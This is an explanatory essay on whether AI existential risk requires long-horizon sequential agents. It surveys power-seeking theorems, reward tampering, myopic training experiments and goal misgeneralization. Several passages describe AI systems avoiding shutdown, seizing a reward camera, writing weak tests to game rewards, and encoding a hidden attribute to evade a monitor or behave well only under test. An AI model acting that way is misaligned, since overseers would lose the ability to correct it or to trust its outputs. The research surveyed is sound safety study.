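# Does an AI existential catastrophe require agents that make sequential decisions?

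## What the claim says

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Some researchers think that the failure of a machine learning system could end humanity or permanently cripple its future, but they disagree about what kind of system could do it. Some think the danger comes only or mainly from competent systems that make sequential decisions, which means that each action they choose changes the situation in which they choose the next. Others think that systems that only label, predict, rank or design could do comparable damage through the people who use them, through errors at scale or through their combined effect on society.

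Four familiar systems show how wide the range is. An image classifier takes in a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". It influences the world only through the doctor or program that reads its output. A video recommender takes in a person's viewing history and a catalogue, and outputs a ranking. The person watches something near the top, and that choice is added to the history used for the next ranking. A chat model that answers one question takes in text, outputs text a fragment at a time, and stops; whatever happens next depends on the reader. A coding agent is given an instruction, such as "make these tests pass", and access to a computer. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages, edits the files and tries again, possibly for hours, and it can alter anything it has permission to change.

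The classifier is the clearest example of an ordinary deep learning system, a trained network that maps an input to an output without pursuing an outcome over many steps. The coding agent is the clearest example of a sequential decision-maker. The recommender fits neither category neatly, because each ranking changes the viewer who will receive the next one, whether or not the system accounts for that change.

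### Existential catastrophe and large harm

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using the term for events that drastically reduce the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints. Extinction means no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who have lost for good the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps prosperous, but with no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

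Any outcome short of these endpoints is at most a large harm, meaning serious damage, up to mass death, from which humanity could recover. A disaster that kills billions is a large harm if the survivors can rebuild. This distinction determines what an argument for existential catastrophe has to prove. Someone who shows that an AI system could wreck the banks or start a regional war still has to explain why dispersed populations, which depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, would all die or never recover.

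The Sienickis put the point as a sum. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, let E be the arrival of any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the chance of escaping all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They give no numbers for these terms, and the formula is ordinary probability accounting, so it supports no forecast. It is useful because its last term covers futures in which no disaster happens but people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. An analyst who looks only for disasters would leave this term out.

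Disempowerment is also the endpoint whose status as a catastrophe depends most on values. Carlsmith states as a separate premise that losing control to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe, because a reader who expected those systems to build a good future could deny it. He doubts that advanced systems would converge on good aims just because those aims are right, and he is concerned with disempowerment that humanity never chose.

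### How systems learn and how far ahead they look

In supervised learning, engineers show a network many examples with the right answers attached and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match. Image classifiers learn this way, and chat models begin similarly, by learning to predict the next fragment of human-written text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, its environment responds and returns a numerical reward, and training pushes the system toward behaviour that collects more reward over time. Developers commonly combine the methods by applying reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from human text.

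In the second case, training produces a policy, which is a rule that determines what the system does next from what it has observed. A policy may involve planning that no one can see. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) contrast a chess network that proposes a move immediately with a chess program that searches a tree of possible continuations. They describe the network's learned behaviour as a form of implicit planning.

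A system's horizon is how far ahead the consequences lie that count in its choice of action. Reinforcement learning often expresses it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards to come are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training favours actions that raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0, the system is myopic, meaning that only the first reward affects its choice. When γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the first counts for less than one thirty-thousandth of its full value. When γ is 0.99, the same reward counts for more than a third. A small increase in γ can therefore make distant consequences matter much more to the system's choice.

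Two video recommenders can have the same inputs and outputs but different training objectives. One is trained to predict the next click, while the other is trained by reinforcement learning to raise total viewing over a year, so a ranking that slowly changes a person's tastes can increase its reward. The two may look identical to an observer on any one evening. A myopic objective doesn't rule out this kind of influence, either. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that, under some training procedures, even a simple predictor can drift into shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

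### Four ways to define an agent

An agent here means something that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to cause, and that can carry them out. The main difficulty is defining "because", which researchers have tried to do in different ways.

Carlsmith describes the systems he considers dangerous by three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A system counts as planning if its behaviour is close enough to planning that an observer can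 predict it on that basis, whatever its internal machinery. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not. The Go program AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith is unsure about GPT-3, an early large language model, because an observer cannot tell from text that reads like a plan whether the system planned in order to write it.

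Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning covers both decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions over a long period. In their example, a person writing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. WebGPT, a language model that browses the web, can do part of this from the topic alone, and the user no longer decides which papers matter.

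*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list of traits with an experiment. The experimenter changes how a system's actions affect the world, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. The paper's smallest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right but slips the wrong way on ice one time in four, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for stepping left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts stepping left passes the test. A rock that blocks a pipe fails it, because no change to the pipe will alter the rock.

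A thermostat fails the same test, because it would go on as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

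Bengio and colleagues describe agency in terms of three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to match the observed frequencies of its labels has no preference, but one that gives a single label double weight does. On this account, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goal of its own, but further training usually gives it one, and a user can also give it one by writing the goal into the prompt at every step.

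The authors judge some of the four opening systems, or close relatives of them, themselves. The other verdicts below follow from their wording.

| System | Carlsmith: does it plan? | Chan and colleagues: how agentic? | Kenton and colleagues: does it adapt? | Bengio and colleagues: which pillars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Low, unless its labels trigger actions directly | No | Narrow intelligence |
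| Video recommender | Only if it uses a model of viewers to pursue an objective | Middling; more with a long training horizon | Not when frozen; possibly yes together with regular retraining | Narrow intelligence, few affordances, a goal if trained to raise viewing |
| Chat model, one answer | Unclear from the answer | Low to middling; the reader stands between answer and effect | Open to dispute | Intelligence, few affordances, usually a goal after tuning |
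| Coding agent | Very probably | High on all four | Open to dispute | All three |

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, divide agency into seven capacities, from representation to autonomy. They report that researchers do not typically regard image recognisers as agents, nor AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But the definitions still differ in how they treat the classifier. If its output controls a factory gate with no guard on duty, its directness of impact rises even though the network has not changed, because Chan and colleagues measure a system in its setting. The gate makes no difference for Kenton and colleagues, who consider the policy.

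The coding agent is a more serious case. Its internal numbers usually stay fixed while it works, so a literal reader of *Discovering Agents* could deny that it is an agent, but that reading would be a poor guide to danger. The coding agent reads the results of its commands and can learn in plain language that an action now has a different effect, as can the humans whom Kenton and colleagues count as agents. Whether this counts as a changed policy or as one fixed policy meeting new inputs depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Systems whose internal numbers are frozen do not explicitly optimise an objective after deployment, but they might behave as if they did. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on when capable agents bring about disaster, leaves for future work the question of when such systems are safe.

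The chat model shows how a system could be an agent without making sequential decisions. Carlsmith allows that a system which only answers questions can be an agent, and that a system can plan for the sake of a single action. If a chat model chose its one answer for its effect on what the reader would do over the following year, it would take one action with a horizon of a year. The number of actions and the horizon can vary separately, so a defender of the claim has to say which of them makes a system dangerous.

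Carlsmith grants that one can talk directly about AI systems that end up causing existential catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives. This would avoid disputes over the word "agency", but it would give no reason to expect such behaviour. He finds the strongest reason in instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals make the same means useful, including resources and freedom from interference. The case for caring about agency is therefore causal, and it can hold even if the boundary of agency is quite vague.

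### Three versions of the claim

The strict claim is that no existential catastrophe from machine learning is possible unless a machine learning system is a competent sequential agent. Because the claim is about possibility, one sound counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a path from an ordinary deep learning system to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, with no such agent along the way. A path that ends in a large but lesser harm would not refute the claim.

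Bengio and colleagues come close to the strict claim. They hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, and that removing any one would mitigate most categories of that risk. But their claim covers only loss of control, and they warn that a malicious user could use even their own goal-free design to make biological weapons. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower thesis about one class of system. They reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced supervised learner, trained to imitate humans, would present an extinction risk. Neither work makes the strict claim in full. Proving that capable agents are dangerous would not establish it either, because other kinds of system might also be dangerous.

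The Sienickis reject the strict claim. They argue that only some paths to catastrophe involve autonomy, persistence and strategic competence. A system with little autonomy can help a harmful user, and a single action can matter without sophisticated planning. They deliberately don't work out any path in operational detail, so their analysis puts the burden of proof on defenders of the strict claim but doesn't provide a complete counterexample.

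The likelihood claim is easier to defend. It says that most of the probability of such a catastrophe runs through competent sequential agents. One outlandish scenario cannot refute it, because what matters is a share:

P(catastrophe through such agents) ÷ P(catastrophe from machine learning).

A good argument that this share is half or less would refute the claim. Carlsmith comes closest to holding the claim. He calls power-seeking the "most salient route" to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour. He argues that a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has and will not resist when people try to stop it, so he finds it hard to see why they would fail to contain the problem in time. This is a strong reason to doubt that accidents people can see and reverse would lead to existential catastrophe. It is weaker when people notice too late or depend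 on the system too much to switch it off, and it does not apply to deliberate misuse, which is not unintended behaviour.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking systems with his three properties at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. These figures estimate the risk from agents but not the total risk from machine learning, so they don't determine what share of the total comes from agents. If all other machine learning routes together added 3 percentage points to a 10 per cent risk from agents, agents would account for about three quarters of the total. If the other routes added 20 points, agents would account for a third. Carlsmith also notes that his premises give only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking, because systems that lack one of the three properties might also seek power.

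Some catastrophes could involve both agents and non-agentic systems. For example, a warning classifier might mistake a flock of birds for missiles, and an autonomous command system might act on the label. Without a rule for classifying such cases, two analysts could agree on every scenario and still attribute different shares of catastrophes to agents. A sensible rule attributes a catastrophe to agents if it would not have happened with a non-agentic system in the command system's place.

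On the wide claim, some competent agent is necessary, but it may be a person, an organisation or a combination of people and machines. Chai and Railton observe that an organised group can itself be capable of agency, and Carlsmith also treats nations and corporations as agent-like, though he classes them as "human". If a terrorist used a design tool in an attack that led to an existential catastrophe, the case would refute the strict claim but fit the wide one. If any human choice counted, nothing could refute the wide claim, because people build, buy and switch on every AI system. To have content, it must require an agent that steers events toward the catastrophic outcome, or toward a goal that the outcome serves, with enough skill to make a difference. A catastrophe that grew out of errors or piecemeal decisions, with nobody steering toward either, would then refute it. *Two Types of AI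 Existential Risk* (2024) describes a candidate, in which smaller harms caused by AI slowly weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes irreversible collapse.

Which version of the claim is right matters for research budgets and law. If the strict or the likelihood claim is right, safety researchers should concentrate on how systems acquire goals, how far ahead they plan and whether people can stop them. Regulators could base legal duties on how long a system acts on its own, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) recommends, and developers could try to make AI safe by building powerful systems without goals, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose. If only the wide claim is right, such rules would miss a biological design tool that answers one query at a time, and controls on users and dangerous materials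 would matter at least as much. If all three are wrong, some of the work would be on questions that few people would call AI safety, such as how much a power grid or a ministry relies on a model's output and whether it could manage without it.

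## Why long horizons make a failure more dangerous

The usual argument that agents pose a special danger starts with why they would acquire resources. Money, computing power and access to other people's machines are often of little use to an agent when it gets them but very useful later. Only an agent whose choices depend on later consequences has a reason to seek them, and the further ahead it looks, the more delay and risk it will accept to get them.

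### What the discount factor does

Suppose a system has two ways to spend its time. Working earns 1 unit of reward at every step. Acquiring resources earns nothing at the first step and 2 units at every step after that, because the system then works with better equipment. With discount factor γ, working from the start is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ),

and acquiring resources first is worth

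0 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ ÷ (1 − γ).

The total for acquiring is larger whenever γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 for working and 18 for acquiring. At γ = 0.4, they are about 1.67 and 1.33, so the system chooses to work. A myopic system, with γ = 0, compares 1 with 0 and never acquires anything. Raising the later reward from 2 units to 2 million would not change its choice.

The longer it takes to acquire resources, the higher γ must be for doing so to be the better choice. If it takes ten steps without reward instead of one, γ must be above about 0.93, and if it takes a hundred, above about 0.993. A higher γ also makes more risk acceptable. Suppose people may notice the attempt at the first step and shut the system down for good, leaving it with no reward. The attempt is then worth making if the chance of shutdown is below about 17 per cent at γ = 0.6, or below about 49 per cent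 at γ = 0.99.

In the example, the system's motive to acquire resources comes entirely from the later terms of the sum. This is true whatever the reward is for, and even though the system doesn't value power for its own sake. Acquiring resources need not be harmful, since a system could earn and buy them.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

In the example, resources double the later reward by assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how often something like this holds when nobody knows the agent's goal. It uses Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of situations, or states, a set of actions in each, fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as the model allows. The paper defines a state's power, roughly,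 as the best an agent could do from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and does not by itself imply power over anyone.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads through a room to one end state, and the right path leads through a room to three, of which the agent can pick one. It then stays in its end state for good. Independent random draws between 0 and 1 set the reward of every room and end state. An agent that looks very far ahead cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four. The left room's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the right room's power is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

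An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward in the next room. Each of the two rooms is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent goes right half the time. At γ = 0.5 it goes right 67.5 per cent of the time, and at γ = 0.9 just under 75 per cent. The maze and the reward probabilities are the same in each case, so the tendency to go right comes entirely from the longer horizon.

The theorem itself does not require rewards to be drawn independently. If a reward function sends a far-sighted agent to the left, swapping the reward of the left end state with that of one on the right produces a function that sends the agent to the right. Turner and colleagues considered every way of reassigning a given set of rewards among the states. They proved that at least as many reassignments favour the larger branch as favour the smaller, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller.

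The result matters for safety because it applies to shutdown. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, which leaves a machine with one option instead of the many it has while on. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, most reassignments of the rewards make avoiding shutdown optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

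The proofs cover optimal policies in finite models where the agent sees the full state, but they don't cover harm to others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources to the detriment of everyone else. Heading for the state with more power is also not always optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which moving north leads to a state with power 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with power 2/3, yet moving north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most goals.

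### How competent an agent has to be

Trained systems rarely play optimally outside simple games, so a theorem that assumes optimal play may not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with retargetability, which means that changing a setting of the decision procedure, such as its reward function, changes which outcome it brings about.

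In their example, Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes to the ghost and dies. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's sends him to a fruit instead. Each setting of the utilities that leads to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival. In general, if every setting that leads to a small set of outcomes has n distinct partners that lead to a larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. This result doesn't require the agent to choose optimally.

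The condition is so weak that a procedure which picks one of the three outcomes at random meets it. The procedure must still be able to carry out its pick, and Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. They found that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, lacks this ability in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character explores a temple full of traps. DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of reward will make it leave, so it is not retargetable in the relevant way. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay for the key in the first room if keys were worth more than swords, and would leave for the sword if the values were swapped.

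This loosens what "competent" must mean in the claim that only competent sequential agents threaten humanity's future. The agent has to be able to reach many kinds of outcome reliably enough that its training determines which one it pursues, but it need not be optimal or better than people at everything. Useful general systems have this property almost by design, because developers want the same methods to produce agents that clean rooms and agents that book flights. Incompetence can therefore hide a bad incentive. Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they could not learn the action sequences needed to resist their designers, rather than because their rewards gave them no reason to resist.

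The same paper also shows that a longer horizon can reverse which actions a procedure tends to choose. The character in *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with five possible actions. Suppose four are fatal. A procedure that chooses based only on the immediate reward of each action will pick a fatal one under most settings, simply because there are more of them. A procedure that chooses based on where the character will be a thousand steps later will pick the safe one under most settings, because a living character can reach far more game screens.

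### From "useful" to "sought"

These arguments concern what would serve an agent's goals, and they leave open whether real systems will seek power, and how much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the literature tends to conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential catastrophe such as Carlsmith's needs the third claim. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

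He objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues deals mainly with avoiding shutdown. That would explain why an agent trying to disempower people is hard to stop, but not why it would try to do so in the first place. He adds that an agent that wants to save the whales also does better if it keeps its options open.

He next objects with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In these states the agent might, for example, count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions send the agent there. If we accept this, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. We could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states equally and treat Dreamland much as it treats shutdown, but then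 we have given up counting states as a guide to behaviour.

The figure "three times in four" depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which is a problem for anyone who reads it as a forecast. The discounting example doesn't have this problem, because it shows that acquiring resources is the better choice for one given goal and doesn't depend on a count.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. A person who would help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of reshuffled values that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds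 of power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepts that most agents share some instrumental goals but denies that power is one of them. He argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and the claim that agents would want it is empty. In his formal work, he finds that agents have some tendency to preserve their options, but getting rid of humans might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

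In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), Tarsney discusses Gallow's arguments and some earlier ones by Thorstad. He models an agent that moves through a branching tree of choices and chance events toward a final outcome. The agent's goals are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If point A offers everything point B offers and something more, the agent is more likely to choose A. If A widens the range in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose A, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Staying alive, gathering information and acquiring all-purpose resources roughly fit this description. These results are elementary but not trivial, because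 they predict that agents will give something up to gain power.

Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of an agent about whose goals nothing is known. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can choose between two situations. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If the agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, its expected value is 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, its expected value is 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which situation the agent prefers therefore depends on its goals.

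The limit matters less when an agent could gain more power. Near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is attractive to an agent with almost any goals, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. Tarsney therefore expects the idea to predict more about an AI system with a real chance of dominance, and less about one that has many rivals, as people do.

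The reply saves part of the original idea but does not answer Thorstad's main objection. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws, and he allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. For example, if friends are so deferential that any one of them could choose the pizza toppings for the whole group, each has absolute power over the pizza. If power is useful to an agent, we can infer that the agent will seek it, provided that it plans over outcomes and has no competing value strong enough to stop it. No theorem about all possible goals can settle whether training will produce such agents.

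Thorstad thinks systems trained on most of human knowledge are unlikely to misread their goals as crudely as the simple agents in the standard examples. His evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, refused for the right reasons when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer sooner. But the exchange shows only how a model responds to a case described in words, which may be a poor guide to how it acts after training that rewards results.

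### When the goal is the reward itself

One way to answer these critics is to consider a single goal that reinforcement learning might plausibly instil, rather than all possible goals. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne did this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine that the designers have a box that accurately rates the state of the world and displays the rating as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

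An advanced agent, at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses, will try to work out what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, as the designers intended. Another is that it equals whatever number the camera sees. Everything in the agent's experience fits both, and according to the paper there is no reason to expect a strong built-in bias toward the first. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and if it understands the value of information, it probably will. It gets a reward of 1, and from then on it plans to control what the camera sees.

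The failure described so far leaves a broken machine, but it can become a catastrophe if the agent has a long horizon. To collect the most reward over a long future, the agent has to make sure that nobody ever takes the paper away, and another precaution would always lower that risk a little more. Those precautions use energy and materials that people need. The argument depends on the assumptions that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find a way to intervene, and that an advanced enough agent would probably win a contest with people over those resources.

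Suppose the agent already controls the camera and earns 1 per step, but at each step people have a one in a thousand chance of unplugging the camera for good. With γ = 0.999, the agent's expected total is about 500, and eliminating that chance would double it. With γ = 0.5, eliminating it would raise the expected total only from 1.998 to 2. The short-sighted agent might well hold up the paper, but it has almost no reason to fight people for control of the camera.

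*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already pointed out that an agent's reward typically comes from a computer program, and that an agent seeking more reward may have an incentive to alter the program or its output. The paper also describes experiments from the 1950s in which researchers stimulated the pleasure centres of rats directly with an electrode. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne added an explanation of how tampering could lead to conflict with people.

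The argument's weakest assumption is that the trained system plans for reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's claim that reward adjusts a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. For example, a dog trained with biscuits may end up liking to fetch. If trained systems are usually like that, the argument does not apply to them as it stands, and we still need to know which goals they do learn. It would still apply to any capable systems that do plan for reward, even if there are only a few.

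In 2024 Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell applied the argument to policy in a *Science* article, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*. They propose that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is, roughly, an algorithm that prefers one plan to another because it expects the plan to serve a goal better over a long period. They propose a ban instead of a test because a test could not establish whether such an agent is safe. An agent capable enough to be dangerous might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to give it a real opportunity to escape would itself be dangerous.

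The proposal depends on both an agent's capability and its horizon, and it describes losing control of capable agents with long horizons as one existential risk from AI among others. It also assumes that regulators can tell a long-term planner from other systems. Developers at least know the length of the training horizon and could be made to disclose it. But a horizon can be anything from one step to a million, and it isn't obvious how long it has to be before an agent becomes dangerous.

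### What happens when engineers shorten the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on small systems in *MONA* (2025). They studied reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward by behaviour its designers did not want, and focused on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such hacks because it credits an early action with the reward that arrives later. Their method, "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", sets γ to 0, so an action gets no credit for later reward. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds to the reward for each step a judgement of how promising the action looks, without waiting to see how it turns out. The system can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

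The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in ten training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with myopic training. In each episode, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but weak tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer, and then code that did little more than return that answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopically trained model got less measured reward but wrote better code. It had also tried pairing weak tests with code of this kind during training, but the training did not reinforce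 it.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality matched it every time. In five runs with each method, both kinds of training brought the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet the ordinary model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the myopic model's stayed the same.

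The ordinary model had learned to use the tone of its summaries to pass the applicant's nationality to itself. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, its summary described "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". At one point they accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still didn't mention it. They suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training began. If so, a model inclined to keep nationality out of its text still learned, from rewards for results, to base its decisions on nationality, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o.

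The third experiment was a toy version of the camera story. An agent on a grid could push two blocks toward a hole. Each block in the hole earned 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. The designers wanted one block in the hole. An agent could deliver both by first pushing a block in front of the camera, which earned more in total if it took fewer than a hundred extra steps. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did as intended, and with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task well and didn't block the camera.

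Because the two methods received the same feedback in each comparison, the difference in behaviour comes from the horizon over which training assigned credit. This is unusually clean evidence that the horizon plays a causal role, but the settings were simple. The language-model tasks had two steps per episode, and the researchers designed all three settings so that a hack was available. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions between two agents, they expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding but then settled into competitive bidding, as the myopic agents did. The experiments show that a longer horizon can produce hidden misbehaviour, but not how often it would do so in a deployed system, and nothing in them resembles an attempt to gain power over people.

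Farquhar and colleagues also show that a short horizon protects less than it seems to. In a variant of the loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the reward for that step now depended on the final outcome, and the model went back to encoding nationality in its summaries. A regulator who asked only for the value of γ would have missed this. The researchers also think their method would struggle to produce a move like AlphaGo's thirty-seventh in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took that move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant, so no overseer would have approved it beforehand. The researchers don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because they thought people could still detect and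 correct those systems' misbehaviour.

Myopic training also does not prevent harm in a single step. A myopic model can still flatter a user, or write code that looks up the expected answers one by one, if that step earns high reward. The researchers therefore advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than one in which the system could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. This advice assumes that a system that looks only one step ahead could have such an effect. In the discounting argument, the theorems and the camera argument, looking far ahead gives a capable agent a motive to gain and keep power. That is a good reason to fear such agents more than other systems of similar skill, but it does not rule out a catastrophe caused by a system without that motive.

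## Competent and incompetent failures

A capability failure occurs when a system becomes incompetent, usually in conditions unlike its training. In a competent failure, the system keeps its skill but uses it toward an outcome nobody intended. The distinction matters because a motive to gain power is harmless in a system too incompetent to act on it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed both incompetently and competently. The agent had to cross a simulated landscape full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it failed incompetently, getting stuck near the top of the map.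 When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, it failed competently, skilfully following the bot from sphere to sphere and losing reward, even though it could observe the losses. It would have done better by doing nothing or moving at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

Many researchers fear competent failures more for this reason. A broken system tends to stop or flounder, while a skilled one gets somewhere.

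### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known competent failure comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, and the discount factor was 0.999, which gave the agent a long horizon. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

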